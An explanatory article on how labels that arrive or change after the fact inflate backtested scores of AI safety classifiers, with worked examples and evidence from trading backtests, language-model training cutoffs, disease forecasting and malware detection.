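# Look-ahead bias from late labels in the evaluation of AI safety classifiers

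## What look-ahead bias is and how late labels enter a score

A safety classifier is a model that marks a prompt, a reply, a conversation or an account as harmful or harmless. Companies that run AI chatbots use these classifiers to block requests and to pick out accounts for review. The classifier has to decide at once, but the evidence that would prove it right or wrong may take weeks or months to arrive. Developers often test a classifier on old traffic, and by then the late evidence is in the same database as the traffic. A good score on old traffic may therefore depend partly on information that nobody had when the decision was due.

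In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot on 3 March for a script that reports which servers on a list run an outdated mail program. System administrators often ask for such scripts, and a reviewer who samples the conversation that afternoon labels it harmless. On 3 June, investigators looking into a series of break-ins find that the user chose victims with the script, and they change the label to harmful. The request now has an *early label*, the one on record when the classifier made its decision, and a *late label* (or hindsight label), which someone added or corrected afterwards.

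Labels can arrive well after the activity they describe. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed in mid-September 2025 but understood only after an investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that it used the lessons to strengthen its safeguards. Any developer should use such lessons, but one who rebuilds a classifier with what was learned by August and then tests it on traffic from March may get a score that no classifier could have earned in March.

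### Two dates for every piece of data

A *backtest* replays past data to estimate how a system would have performed then. *Look-ahead bias* occurs when a past decision in the backtest depends on information that became available only later. The term comes from finance. Machine-learning researchers treat it as a kind of data leakage, which *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines as introducing information about the prediction target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from".

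*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) gives every piece of data two dates. The *reference time* is the moment the data describe, and the *availability time* is the moment someone could first have used them. The late label on the server script has a reference time of 3 March and an availability time of 3 June. Fonseca writes a piece of data as a pair ⟨v, α⟩, where v is the value and α its availability time. A decision at time t may use the pair only if α ≤ t. The same rule gives a test for a whole backtest, and Fonseca builds a formal proof on that test. The test alters everything that became available after t and runs the replay again. If any decision dated t changes, the replay looks ahead.

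Many databases keep only one of the two dates. When the investigators correct the label in June, the new value overwrites the old one in the row for 3 March. An analyst who later asks for "everything up to 31 March" gets the June label under a March date, much as a trader may get restated company accounts under the date of the original ones. Splitting the data by date, so that the classifier trains on older cases and is tested on newer ones, doesn't fix this, because the split orders the cases without changing their labels. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) makes the same point about trading, where two backtests can share the same split and still use different information at the moment of decision.

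The rule also allows a classifier to learn from a label that took a long time to arrive, as long as it arrived before the classifier was built. If investigators closed a January case in February, a classifier built on 1 March may learn from it.

Disease forecasting provides an unusually clear measurement of how much a score can gain from data that wasn't available at the time of the forecast. A team had reported that ERA, an AI system that writes forecasting software, predicted American COVID-19 hospitalisations in the 2024/25 season with 11% less error than the ensemble forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced nearly all of that gain to revised data. The CDC ensemble had worked in real time from hospital counts that later changed, while ERA was run after the season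 with the corrected counts. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the last available count was later revised. Where it changed by 1% or less, the two systems were equally accurate. Where it changed by more than 25%, ERA's error was 31% lower. The nine forecasts with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the total difference. The retrospective test therefore could not show whether ERA was better than the ensemble. These findings don't show that ERA forecasts badly, and a revised version came first for all three diseases when it entered the next season's competition in real time.

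### Marking a decision against what happened later

The problem with ERA was the information it used to make its forecasts. Comparing a forecast with the later outcome is a separate step that every backtest requires. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, described this step in a 1996 document published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A bank compares each day's value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss it should rarely exceed, with the profit or loss that followed. The BIS rulebook still defines backtesting as a comparison of model estimates with profits and losses.

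The same holds for the server script. Whether the request was part of an attack is a question of fact, and the June investigators were better able to determine it than the reviewer was on the afternoon of 3 March. If the classifier let the request through, it missed a harmful case. We can use later knowledge to count that miss because the knowledge played no part in the decision.

An evaluator must also choose *which* later label to use. Economists have faced the same problem for decades because governments keep revising their statistics. In *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, Croushore (2005) asks "what do we use as actuals?" and gives the example of American output growth in the first quarter of 1977. The first published figure was an annual rate of 5.2%. The official figure had risen as high as 9.6% by 1981 and 1982, but it was 4.9% in later data. Croushore answers that the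 choice depends on the purpose. A forecaster trying to predict the first announcement should use that announcement as the actual value, while a forecaster of the true level of output has more reason to use later data. By the same reasoning, a company should use early labels to measure how well its classifier reproduces a reviewer's first judgement. To measure how much harm the classifier catches, it needs late labels and the date it took them, since an investigator can also be wrong and a label can change twice.

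### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Evaluators score a classifier by counting cases. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier flags 60 of them and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its *recall*, the share of harmful cases it flags, is 60%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 1%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 60 out of 159, or 38%.

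Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. If only 10 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would yield roughly 106 flags, of which 6 would be correct, a precision of about 6%. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that a detector can look excellent on a plot of recall against false positive rate and still be impractical, because attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

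Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on how often harm occurs. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, therefore use recall and the complement of the false positive rate to distinguish a worsening classifier from a change in the frequency of harm. This only partly protects against the effect of late labels. Recall stays the same if there are more harmful cases of the same kind, but an investigation tends to add a different kind, cases that looked innocent at first. Recall can then fall a long way even though the classifier hasn't changed.

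### How later knowledge gets into the decision

Errors of this kind are common. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage or related faults in 329 papers, a number they regard as a lower bound. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in each. These counts don't isolate late labels, so they don't show how much late labels add to a score. The surveys are more useful for their descriptions of how such errors enter an evaluation.

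Late labels enter a score most directly through the training set. Suppose that the training set contains scripts from February, similar to the one of 3 March, with labels that investigators assigned in June. The classifier will learn to flag such scripts and will do well on the March request, but a classifier built in March would have been trained on the same February scripts labelled "harmless". Arp and colleagues tested the effect of wrong training labels by randomly flipping 9.7% of them in DREBIN, a collection of Android apps used in malware research. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, fell from 0.95 to 0.73, then recovered to 0.93 after an automatic clean-up of the labels. The size of that drop doesn't carry over to safety classifiers, because early labels don't err at random but mostly miss well-disguised harm. DREBIN also doesn't record when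 each malicious app appeared in the wild, according to *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020), so every study that uses it is at risk of leakage from later attacks.

Even with clean training labels, late labels can enter a score through the choice of threshold. Classifiers usually produce a number, and the developer picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. A developer who tries several thresholds on the test cases and keeps the one that agrees best with the late labels has used those labels to shape every decision in the test. Arp and colleagues list this among their pitfalls and note that the chosen setting may be hard to reproduce on live traffic. A similar problem occurs in bond research. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) examines trading strategies for which researchers discarded extreme returns using a cut-off computed from the full sample, including months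 still in the investor's future. It measures the bias as the reported return, which no investor could have earned, minus the achievable one.

Look-ahead bias can also enter through the choice of model, as an example from Croushore shows. The US Commerce Department published an index of leading indicators that was meant to warn of recessions. In September 1974, ten months into a recession, the index was still rising. The department later changed how it built the index, and the December 1989 version signals the 1973 recession in advance. Anyone who tested that version on the 1970s would have credited it with a warning that nobody received at the time.

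*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how different kinds of leakage change AUC in experiments on a collection of 2,047 benchmark datasets. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting test information influence the choice of model raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.045. Ignoring time order raised it by 0.023 on average across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, while leaks that affected only averaged parameters made almost no difference. These effects are modest, but the experiments were not designed around labels that change months after the event, so they are weak evidence that the effect of late labels is also modest.

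A third way late labels can enter a score is through the selection of test cases. Malware researchers often drop apps that too few antivirus scanners have detected, because the labels are doubtful. Arp and colleagues object that a detector would usually lack the scanner verdicts in practice, and they advise against removing cases with uncertain labels from test data. Doubtful cases are often the hard ones. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline patients, which probably made its model look better than it was. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be to test only on requests whose early and late labels agree. That would exclude the server script and every other case the first reviewer misjudged.

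Arp and colleagues also suggest waiting until labels have settled before using them, which is good advice for scoring a classifier. But if the settled labels also go into training under the dates of the original cases, the classifier can learn from labels that weren't yet available on those dates, which is the look-ahead bias the wait was meant to avoid.

Finally, an input may record somebody's later suspicion. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. *bioLeak* (2026) warns that billing codes, procedures and medication in hospital records can all come after the diagnosis and reveal it. The closest parallel to a chatbot account is perhaps the loan example in LeDataSciFi's *Data Leakage Defined*, a course textbook. A bank's records show which employees last spoke to a borrower, and contact with certain employees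 predicts default because they specialize in troubled loans. An account database may likewise contain a field for "sent to senior review" or "suspended".

If the senior review began after the decision that the backtest replays, the field is look-ahead in the strict sense. If it began before, the classifier could legitimately have used the field, but its success would add little, because a person already suspected the account. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, points out that such inputs are more likely to be included by mistake when there are very many inputs to check. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists two warning signs: implausibly good results that depend on one or a few inputs, and a score that falls sharply once the tester splits the data by date. The second sign is ambiguous in safety work, because attackers change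 their methods and a classifier without look-ahead bias may also do worse on newer cases.

### Separating inflation from revision

Late labels can therefore enter a score at two points, when a developer builds the classifier and when a tester marks it. To keep the two apart, let S(a,b) be the score of a classifier built with the labels known at time a and marked against the labels known at time b. Building includes training and the choice of threshold and model. The test cases and all other inputs stay the same. The time of the decision is t, and T is a later time, here three months after t.

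*Look-ahead inflation* is S(T,T) − S(t,T): the marking labels are the same in both terms, and only the labels used for building differ. The *label-revision effect* is S(t,T) − S(t,t): the classifier is the same, and only the marking labels differ. Added together they give the gap between the score with late labels throughout and the score with early labels throughout:

S(T,T) − S(t,t) = [S(T,T) − S(t,T)] + [S(t,T) − S(t,t)]

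Changing one thing at a time in this way has a precedent in economics. Croushore describes three forecasts that Cole ran in 1969. The first used preliminary data throughout, the second fed revised data into a model estimated on preliminary data, and the third used revised data throughout. Comparing the first two showed the direct effect of data errors, and comparing the last two showed their effect on the estimated model.

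In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. Reviewers recognise 60 of the harmful ones on day one and the other 40 after three months. A detector built from early labels flags 55 of the 60 and 5 of the 40. A version built with late labels flags 55 of the 60 and 35 of the 40. Each version also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless requests.

| Built with | Marked against | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
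|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early labels | Early labels | 55/60 = 92% | 104/9,940 = 1.05% | 55/159 = 35% |
| Early labels | Late labels | 60/100 = 60% | 99/9,900 = 1.00% | 60/159 = 38% |
| Late labels | Late labels | 90/100 = 90% | 99/9,900 = 1.00% | 90/189 = 48% |
| Late labels | Early labels | 55/60 = 92% | 134/9,940 = 1.35% | 55/189 = 29% |

For recall, look-ahead inflation is 90 − 60 = 30 points, and the label-revision effect is 60 − 92 = −32 points. The detector available on day one caught 60% of the harm, and the reported 90% comes from a detector that nobody could have built by then. Because the two effects nearly cancel, a developer who compares 92% on early labels with 90% on late labels would wrongly conclude that late labels hardly matter.

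Marking against late labels, by contrast, raises precision by about 3 points, because 5 flags that looked like false alarms on day one turn out to be correct. Building with late labels adds another 10 points. The sign of the revision effect can therefore depend on the measure, even for one classifier on one set of requests.

The definition of inflation holds the marking labels at their late values because early labels cannot show an improvement on cases that the early reviewers missed. The last row of the table gives an example. Against early labels, the detector built with hindsight has the same recall as the other one, so the inflation would seem to be zero. Its precision is lower, since the 35 disguised requests it catches all count as false alarms.

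In the example, late labels inflate the score a lot because they teach the detector to recognise disguised requests. Real cases may differ. Croushore reports experiments in which forecasts of price inflation were clearly better when built on the latest revised data, but forecasts of output growth were not significantly better over the whole period. In the first half of the 1970s, output growth forecasts built on the original data were actually more accurate. The effect of look-ahead bias on a score may therefore be close to zero or even negative, so it needs to be measured in each case.

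The example also assumes that reviewers eventually find all 100 harmful requests. Prati and de Faria point out that in lending and medical screening, the true outcome is often known only for people the model accepted, and that a score based on verified cases alone can be biased. Chatbot investigations may select cases in the opposite way, with investigators opening only those the classifier flagged. In the example, they would then discover 5 of the 40 disguised requests and leave the other 35 labeled harmless. The detector built from early labels would have correctly flagged 60 of the 65 known harmful requests, a recall of 92%, when its true recall is 60%. Late labels correct a score only to the extent that someone investigates the cases the classifier didn't flag.

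## Trading backtests and language models that already know the outcome

Finance is a good place to study look-ahead bias on its own because the outcome of a trading decision is a price that anyone can look up the next day. Researchers can therefore change the information that goes into a strategy without changing the returns used to score it.

### One strategy and two errors

A trading strategy might buy, each month, the tenth of companies with the highest earnings relative to their share price. A backtest of it needs past earnings and a list of companies to choose from, and later information can get into both.

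Companies revise their earnings figures after publishing them. *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (Breitschwerdt, 2015) traces Siemens's operating income for the financial year that ended on 30 September 2012. Siemens announced €7.04 billion in a press release on 8 November, gave €6.93 billion in its audited report of 28 November, and restated the figure as €6.37 billion a year later. A backtest run in 2014 on a database that overwrites old figures would use €6.37 billion as the figure known on 15 November 2012, when the only public figure was €7.04 billion, more than 10% higher.

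Accounts come out late, so analysts commonly delay every figure by two or three months from the end of the financial period. The delay stops the backtest from trading on the Siemens accounts before November 2012, but after that date the backtest still uses the figure from 2013.

Restatements like this are common. Of more than 5,500 companies that Breitschwerdt examined, 78% restated their annual revenue at least once within 400 days, for reasons ranging from mergers to misstatements. Fraud is the clearest example of how a backtest can profit from restated figures. In October 2001 the energy company Enron restated its results for 1997 to 2000 to correct accounting violations. The corrected figures could lead a backtest of the earnings strategy to avoid Enron in 1999, when investors had only the fraudulent figures.

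The list of companies causes a different error. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) compares two ways to invest a dollar in January 2001 and hold it until the end of 2006. One spreads the dollar over the companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in December 2006, and the other over those that were in it in January 2001. The paper reports a "huge difference in performance". Companies that collapse leave the index and companies that have grown enter it, so the 2006 list partly selects for success, an error called *survivorship bias*. This bias probably inflates the results of the earnings strategy more than those of most strategies, because a share price that is low relative to earnings can be a sign of trouble, and the 2006 list leaves out the troubled companies that collapsed.

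The remedy for both errors is *point-in-time data*. A point-in-time database stores each figure's availability time as well as its reference time, and adds new versions without overwriting old ones. The list of companies needs to be stored the same way, since correct earnings figures don't help if the failed companies are missing.

The stored dates also have to show when the data became available. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026) examined one vendor's archive of forecasts for the British electricity market. The forecasts became public between 2.8 and 6.7 hours after their official time of issue, and some changed for up to another 2.7 hours. A backtest that selects forecasts by time of issue can therefore use a forecast that no bidder had at the time of the auction. The study measured how often such errors could occur but not their effect on trading profits.

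Using later figures is not an error when the aim is only to measure a relationship. The textbook chapter *Ball and Brown (1968)* discusses a study that sorted companies into portfolios by their annual earnings and traced their returns over the preceding twelve months. No investor could have held those portfolios, because the earnings were not yet known when the twelve months began. The study still established that earnings and returns are correlated, and it would mislead only a reader who thought an investor could have earned those returns.

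### How much return disappears

Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, in *Rewriting History*, compared seven copies of the same database of analysts' stock recommendations, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matched records differed from one copy to the next. They then ran one strategy over the same dates on several copies, buying the stocks whose average recommendation had improved most and betting against those whose average had worsened most. For the years before 2001, the copies from 2003, 2004 and 2005 overstated the profit by 7.1% to 7.8%, relative to a corrected version of the 2007 copy. For the period from 2001, the 2002 copy overstated it by 17.3%, so most of the profit remained after correction in both periods.

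The errors had the opposite effect on other tests of the same data. The average three-day return around an analyst's upgrade was 2.30% on the 2004 copy and 3.02% on the corrected one, so the faulty records made upgrades look less valuable than they were.

These figures measure the effect of all altered records, and hindsight explains only part of it. Many records had vanished or reappeared because of clerical errors at the vendor, and the corrected 2007 copy is closer to what investors saw at the time than the earlier downloads are. An old download is therefore not necessarily a point-in-time record.

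Revised economic statistics are a purer case of hindsight. Ghysels, Horan and Moench (2012), in *Forecasting through the Rear-view Mirror*, found that revisions account for a sizeable share of these statistics' power to predict returns on US government bonds. In the final version, published in 2018, they still found that real-time data predict bond returns substantially less well than revised data. *Are bond returns predictable with real time macro data* (2023) later applied a different statistical method and found significant predictive power in real-time data too. The amount of predictive power lost by using real-time data seems to depend partly on how well the method uses that data.

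Breitschwerdt's backtests compare overwritten company accounts, delayed by two or three months, with point-in-time accounts. Breitschwerdt's employer, S&P Capital IQ, sells point-in-time data and so has an interest in finding large differences, but many of the reported differences are small. Among the thousand largest American companies, only 4 of 24 backtests were off by 5 basis points a month or more (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Among the next 2,000, a two-month delay overstated returns by up to 15 basis points a month, and a three-month delay understated them by up to 14.

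Errors of this size can still change which strategy an analyst chooses. Among large European companies, a strategy based on earnings returned 335% over about 15 years on point-in-time data, while one based on cash flow returned 252%. On overwritten data with a three-month delay, the cash-flow strategy returned 315% and the earnings strategy 275%, so an analyst using that data would have picked the worse strategy.

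Backtest results can differ between two databases for reasons other than hindsight. Du, Huddart and Jiang (2021), in *Lost in Standardization*, tested a strategy based on accruals, the part of a company's earnings that hasn't yet arrived as cash. From 2012 to 2018, the strategy earned significant returns when they computed accruals from companies' original filings, but not when they used Compustat, a standard commercial database. Restatements don't explain the whole difference, because a gap of about 0.28 percentage points a month remained when they used Compustat's unrestated figures. They attribute the remaining gap to the way Compustat fits each company's accounts into standard categories.

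### When the outcome is in the training text

Point-in-time data control what goes into a strategy. If the strategy uses a large language model, later information can also come from the model itself, because its pretraining (the initial training on a huge collection of text) may have included reports of what happened next. Fonseca points out that inspecting a trading system's code cannot rule this out, even if the code supplies only information from the right date. The model also counts as data, and its availability time can't be earlier than its *training cutoff*, the date its training text ends. A backtest that uses a model from 2023 for a decision in 2020 therefore has look-ahead bias, whatever the prompt contains.

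*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) examines this bias in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a cutoff in December 2023. In one example, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan on 28 July 2020 to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares traded up by about 318% the next day. The researchers gave the model only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date of 29 July, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If the model correctly rates the loan headline as good news in a backtest, nobody can tell whether its answer came from the headline or from the recalled price.

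Gao and colleagues turned the query into a measure. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and its *lookahead propensity* (LAP) for a company on a given day is

LAP = P(up) + P(down).

An LAP near 1 means that the model predicts a direction without any news, and an LAP near 0 means that it abstains. LAP was at least 0.95 in about 23% of the sample's cases from 2012 to 2023. In 2024, after the cutoff, it was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries. The direction recalled without any headline predicted the next day's return in the half of the sample with higher LAP, but not in the other half.

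The model might still make no use of such recall when it rates a headline. To find out, the researchers had it rate 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then estimated

return = φ · rating + η · LAP + δ · (rating × LAP) + controls,

where the return is the next day's, in per cent. If recall has no influence on the ratings, δ should be zero, because a rating should predict returns equally well whether or not the model recalls the outcome. The estimates were φ = 0.141 and δ = 0.162. A rating one step higher thus went with a return 0.14 points higher at a LAP of 0 and 0.30 points higher at a LAP of 1. An increase in LAP of one standard deviation strengthened the rating's effect by about 32% of its average. In a second test, the model read transcripts of companies' earnings calls to predict their capital spending two quarters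 ahead, and the corresponding figure was about 12%.

The evidence that the model recalls outcomes is strong, since the query gives it no other basis for an answer. How much recall adds to the ratings is less certain. LAP was highest in 2020, a year of heavy press coverage and large price swings, and headlines may matter more at such times. Gao and colleagues repeated the regression on 7,568 headlines from 2024 and found that δ was no longer significant. But LAP hardly varies in 2024, so that regression was unlikely to detect any effect, whatever its cause. Gao and colleagues present their test as a way to detect contamination, not to measure its exact size.

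A simpler design compares a model's results before and after its cutoff, but the same study shows that this can mislead. In the headline test, a rating one step higher went with a return 0.21 points higher before the cutoff and 0.44 points higher after it. In the earnings-call test of capital spending, the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.23 points, although the later sample covers only three quarters and the regression has different controls. From these changes alone, an analyst would find no look-ahead bias in the headline test and a lot in the earnings-call test, whereas the recall measure indicates more in the headline test.

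*Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) used language models to pick stocks from analysts' reports and found that returns after the cutoffs it assigns to the models were even higher than in the full sample. For the parts of the reports that discuss a company's strategy, the gap in return between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stocks ranged from 1.81% to 5.28%, depending on the model. The study treats this as compelling evidence that leakage doesn't drive its results. It is good evidence that the models can extract something useful from reports whose outcomes weren't in their training data. But recall may still have contributed to the earlier returns, because the market also differed between the two periods.

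A cleaner comparison tests different models on the same period. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with families of models in which each member's training text stops at a different date. To check the cutoffs, it measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. For a model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity rose steadily on text from later years. The study then estimated how much exposure to later text strengthens a model's signals about stock returns. This premium was 40.1 basis points for the base version of PIT-4B, 12.2 for its instruction-following version, and 26.4 for the instruction-following version of DatedGPT. A third family, ChronoGPT, showed no significant premium, but its signals were weak to begin with, so later text had little to improve.

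These results vary widely with the model and task. Developers can't easily fix the problem through the prompt. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still recalled past values after researchers masked identifying details and told the models to respect a historical cutoff.

### From prices to harm labels

A safety classifier built on a language model has the same weakness when developers test it on attacks published before the model's training cutoff. For example, once a jailbreak (a prompt written to get a chatbot to break its safety rules) is public, web pages may reproduce it and label it as a jailbreak. If the model was pretrained on those pages, its pretraining data included both the test case and its label. The classifier may then have higher recall on such attacks than on new ones, even if the developer kept all late labels out of the classifier's own training data.

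The trading studies suggest that a developer can test the classifier on attacks that first appeared after the base model's training cutoff, and can also probe the base model for signs that it recalls older attacks. With only the first check, the developer couldn't tell whether a lower score on newer attacks came from the lack of recall or from drift, the change in attacks over time. Changes in the market create the same problem when trading backtests are compared before and after a cutoff.

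The size of the bias measured in finance doesn't carry over to safety classifiers, for which recall can be useful. Kodak's rise on 29 July 2020 will not happen again, so a trader gains nothing from a model that recalls it. But attackers reuse published jailbreaks, and recognising them from pretraining is part of a classifier's job, provided that its base model already existed at the time of the decision. Recall is misleading when a developer uses a score on famous attacks to predict performance on unseen ones. It is less of a concern for private conversations, which don't normally appear on the web. Pretraining data will rarely include them unless a company trains on its own records or an incident reaches the news.

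The marking differs even more, because a backtest is marked against market prices, which are rarely revised. In *Rewriting CRSP's History*, Schwarz, Walter and Weiss (2026) found that 9.62% of monthly returns changed by more than one basis point when the standard database of American stock returns adopted a new format. Nobody disputed the prices themselves. The returns changed almost always because the new version assumes that investors reinvest dividends on a different day. Across several thousand variants of each of 68 common strategies, the average return changed by only 0.34 basis points a month, because the differences mostly cancelled out over time. The label-revision effect on average returns is therefore close to zero here, and a backtest that gains from restated accounts gains almost entirely through look-ahead inflation.

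Harm labels are more like analysts' recommendations, which are also judgements on a scale that somebody chose. In the database that Ljungqvist and colleagues studied, recommendations far from the consensus were especially likely to change. Brokers who adopted a new rating scale sometimes asked the vendor to convert their whole history to it. An AI company that rewrites its usage policy and then relabels old conversations would alter its record in the same way. The new labels would reflect the current policy, which may differ from the one in force when the classifier made its decision.

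Revisable labels also make it harder to avoid leakage from pretraining. A trader can test a model on trades from after its training cutoff and have their outcomes within days. When an evaluator uses conversations from after the cutoff, investigators have had the least time to examine them, so their labels are the least settled. The evaluator can wait for the labels to settle, but by then the developer may have moved to a newer base model with a later cutoff.

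## Malware detection: the same detector scored with early and late training labels

Malware detection is a closer model for AI safety classifiers than trading is, because antivirus verdicts, unlike share prices, often change after the event. A malware detector has to judge a program when it first appears, and antivirus companies may correct their verdicts months later. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) trained the same detector twice, once with the verdicts available at the time and once with the corrected ones. They scored both versions against the corrected verdicts. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the version trained with early labels detected 72% of the malicious files, and the version trained with late labels detected 91%. Because the scoring labels were the same, the 19-point difference is look-ahead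 inflation, S(T,T) − S(t,T).

### How antivirus verdicts change

VirusTotal is a website that runs an uploaded file through dozens of antivirus products and lists their verdicts. Miller and colleagues obtained about 1% of the files that people submitted between January 2012 and June 2014, taken from a random stretch of every hour. The sample contains 1.1 million distinct programs. Many were submitted more than once, and VirusTotal rescanned them each time, so the data show which verdicts existed on which date.

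The products often disagree, so researchers need a rule for combining their results into one label. Miller and colleagues kept the 32 products that appeared in at least 97% of the scans and called a file malicious if four or more of them flagged it.

The number of detections mostly rises over time. Among files with more than one scan, 29.6% had gained at least five detections by the last scan, while only 0.25% had lost five or more. Miller and colleagues attribute this to antivirus companies preferring to miss malware rather than block a legitimate program. According to *Towards more realistic evaluations* (Botacin and Gomes, 2024), the motive is commercial, because customers who can't use a legitimate program are likely to remove the antivirus software and never buy it again. An early verdict of "malicious" is therefore fairly reliable, more so than an early verdict of "harmless". Of the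 roughly 68,000 programs that no product flagged at first, about one in ten turned out to be malicious.

To get late labels, the team had VirusTotal rescan files in February and March 2015, eight months after the collection ended. By then, antivirus companies had had about two years to recognise the files from early 2013. The team skipped files that ten or more products already flagged, because those were unlikely to drop below four detections. Every test used the resulting "gold labels" as the truth.

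### Three tests of one detector

The detector uses logistic regression, which gives each feature of a file a weight and adds up the weights to get a score. Some features come from the file itself, such as its digital signature. Others come from running the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the program does. The team trained an initial model on files from 2012, then tested the detector on files from January 2013 to June 2014, retraining it every week.

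They compared three ways of measuring performance. For *cross-validation*, they split the files at random into parts and tested the detector on each part after training it on the others, so the training data could include files newer than the test files. All training files had gold labels. For *temporally consistent samples*, they trained a new model each week on all earlier files, still with gold labels, and tested it on the coming week's files. For *temporally consistent labels*, they kept the weekly schedule but used only training labels that existed when the model was trained.

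| Order of files | Training labels | Detection at 0.5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gold | 92% | 92% |
| By time | Gold | 91% | 92% |
| By time | Gold, one week after a file appears | – | 84% |
| By time | Gold, four weeks after a file appears | – | 80% |
| By time | Those available at the time | 72% | 76% |

The two middle rows address a weakness in the early labels. VirusTotal rescanned a file only when somebody resubmitted it. If a file looked harmless in week 1 and malicious in week 10, the detector trained on the label "harmless" until week 10, even if a scan in week 5 would have revealed the malware. A company that rescanned its files regularly would have had better labels. Miller and colleagues estimated the possible benefit by revealing every gold label a fixed time after the file first appeared. This overstates the benefit of rescanning,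 because some malware escapes detection for much longer than four weeks. For a company that rescans every week, the inflation at a 1% false positive rate would therefore be between 8 and 16 points.

Half of the 16 points remain even if every label is correct after a week, so that half must come from knowing the correct labels for files less than a week old. A tester who uses settled labels but holds each one back for four weeks would still report 80% instead of 76%, because a fixed delay ignores corrections that take longer, as it does with delayed company accounts.

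The 72% figure probably still includes some hindsight. The team measured the detection rate at the threshold that gave 0.5% false positives against the gold labels, which an operator in 2013 didn't have. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes the same fault in systems that detect network intruders, where researchers set thresholds using the final test data. The fault affects all the tests in Miller and colleagues' comparison alike, so it should distort the differences between the scores less than the scores themselves.

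### Why putting the files in order barely helped

Putting the files in time order stops the detector from learning from files that didn't exist yet, but it lowered the score by at most one point. Suppose a new malicious program gets past all 32 products, and its author releases slightly altered copies over the following months. The products start to flag the original in week 10. In a test with ordered files and gold labels, the original enters the training set after week 1 as "malicious", and the detector can recognise the copies from week 2. In real use, the original would have entered as "harmless" and taught the detector to let the copies through. Miller and colleagues write that a correct label in the training data "circumvents the difficult task of identifying the first instance of the malware".

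The order of the files also mattered little because the team retrained the detector every week, which left malware little time to change between training and testing. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) examined a much longer gap in *TESSERACT*, the extended version of a 2019 conference paper. They used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The detector published with the DREBIN collection had an F1 score of 0.85 in cross-validation. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on the next four years without retraining, time order alone reduced its monthly F1 score to an average of about 0.50.

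Kan and colleagues then retrained the detector every month on all the apps seen so far, and the average rose to 0.79, close to the cross-validated score. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern with weekly retraining. But the 0.79 also depends on late labels. Kan and colleagues treat their labels as correct because VirusTotal verdicts settle after about a year. Settled labels are suitable for scoring the detector, but a detector retrained in March 2015 couldn't have had the settled label of an app from February. Kan and colleagues regard monthly retraining as an upper limit that is too expensive to reach in practice, since somebody would have to label every app. Look-ahead bias probably inflates the score as well, though they didn't measure by how much.

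The two studies therefore don't conflict. If a detector goes years without retraining, cross-validation overestimates its performance mainly because it ignores drift, and testing in time order reveals the overestimate. If the developer retrains the detector every week on fresh files, drift has little effect and most of the overestimate comes from late labels.

*TESSERACT* also requires testers to take malicious and harmless apps from the same period and to use a realistic share of malware. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) show the effect of breaking the first rule. In their experiments with 165,000 apps, detectors trained on old malware and new harmless apps learned to tell old apps from new ones, and reached F1 scores of up to 99%. Liu and colleagues also reviewed 30 earlier studies and found that 29 lacked a realistic design.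 These errors concern the dates of the apps, not the dates of their labels.

### Antivirus products that help to set their own marks

Miller and colleagues also compared their detector with the products on VirusTotal, but they warn that the comparison is circular because the products' verdicts, and not the detector's, determine the gold labels. A file is labeled malicious if at least four products flag it, so when four products wrongly flag a harmless file, their false alarms count as correct detections. This makes the products' false positive rates look lower than they are.

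One remedy is to leave out a product's vote when scoring that product, but that would give each product a different set of labels. Miller and colleagues kept a single set because a correction would only have increased their detector's lead.

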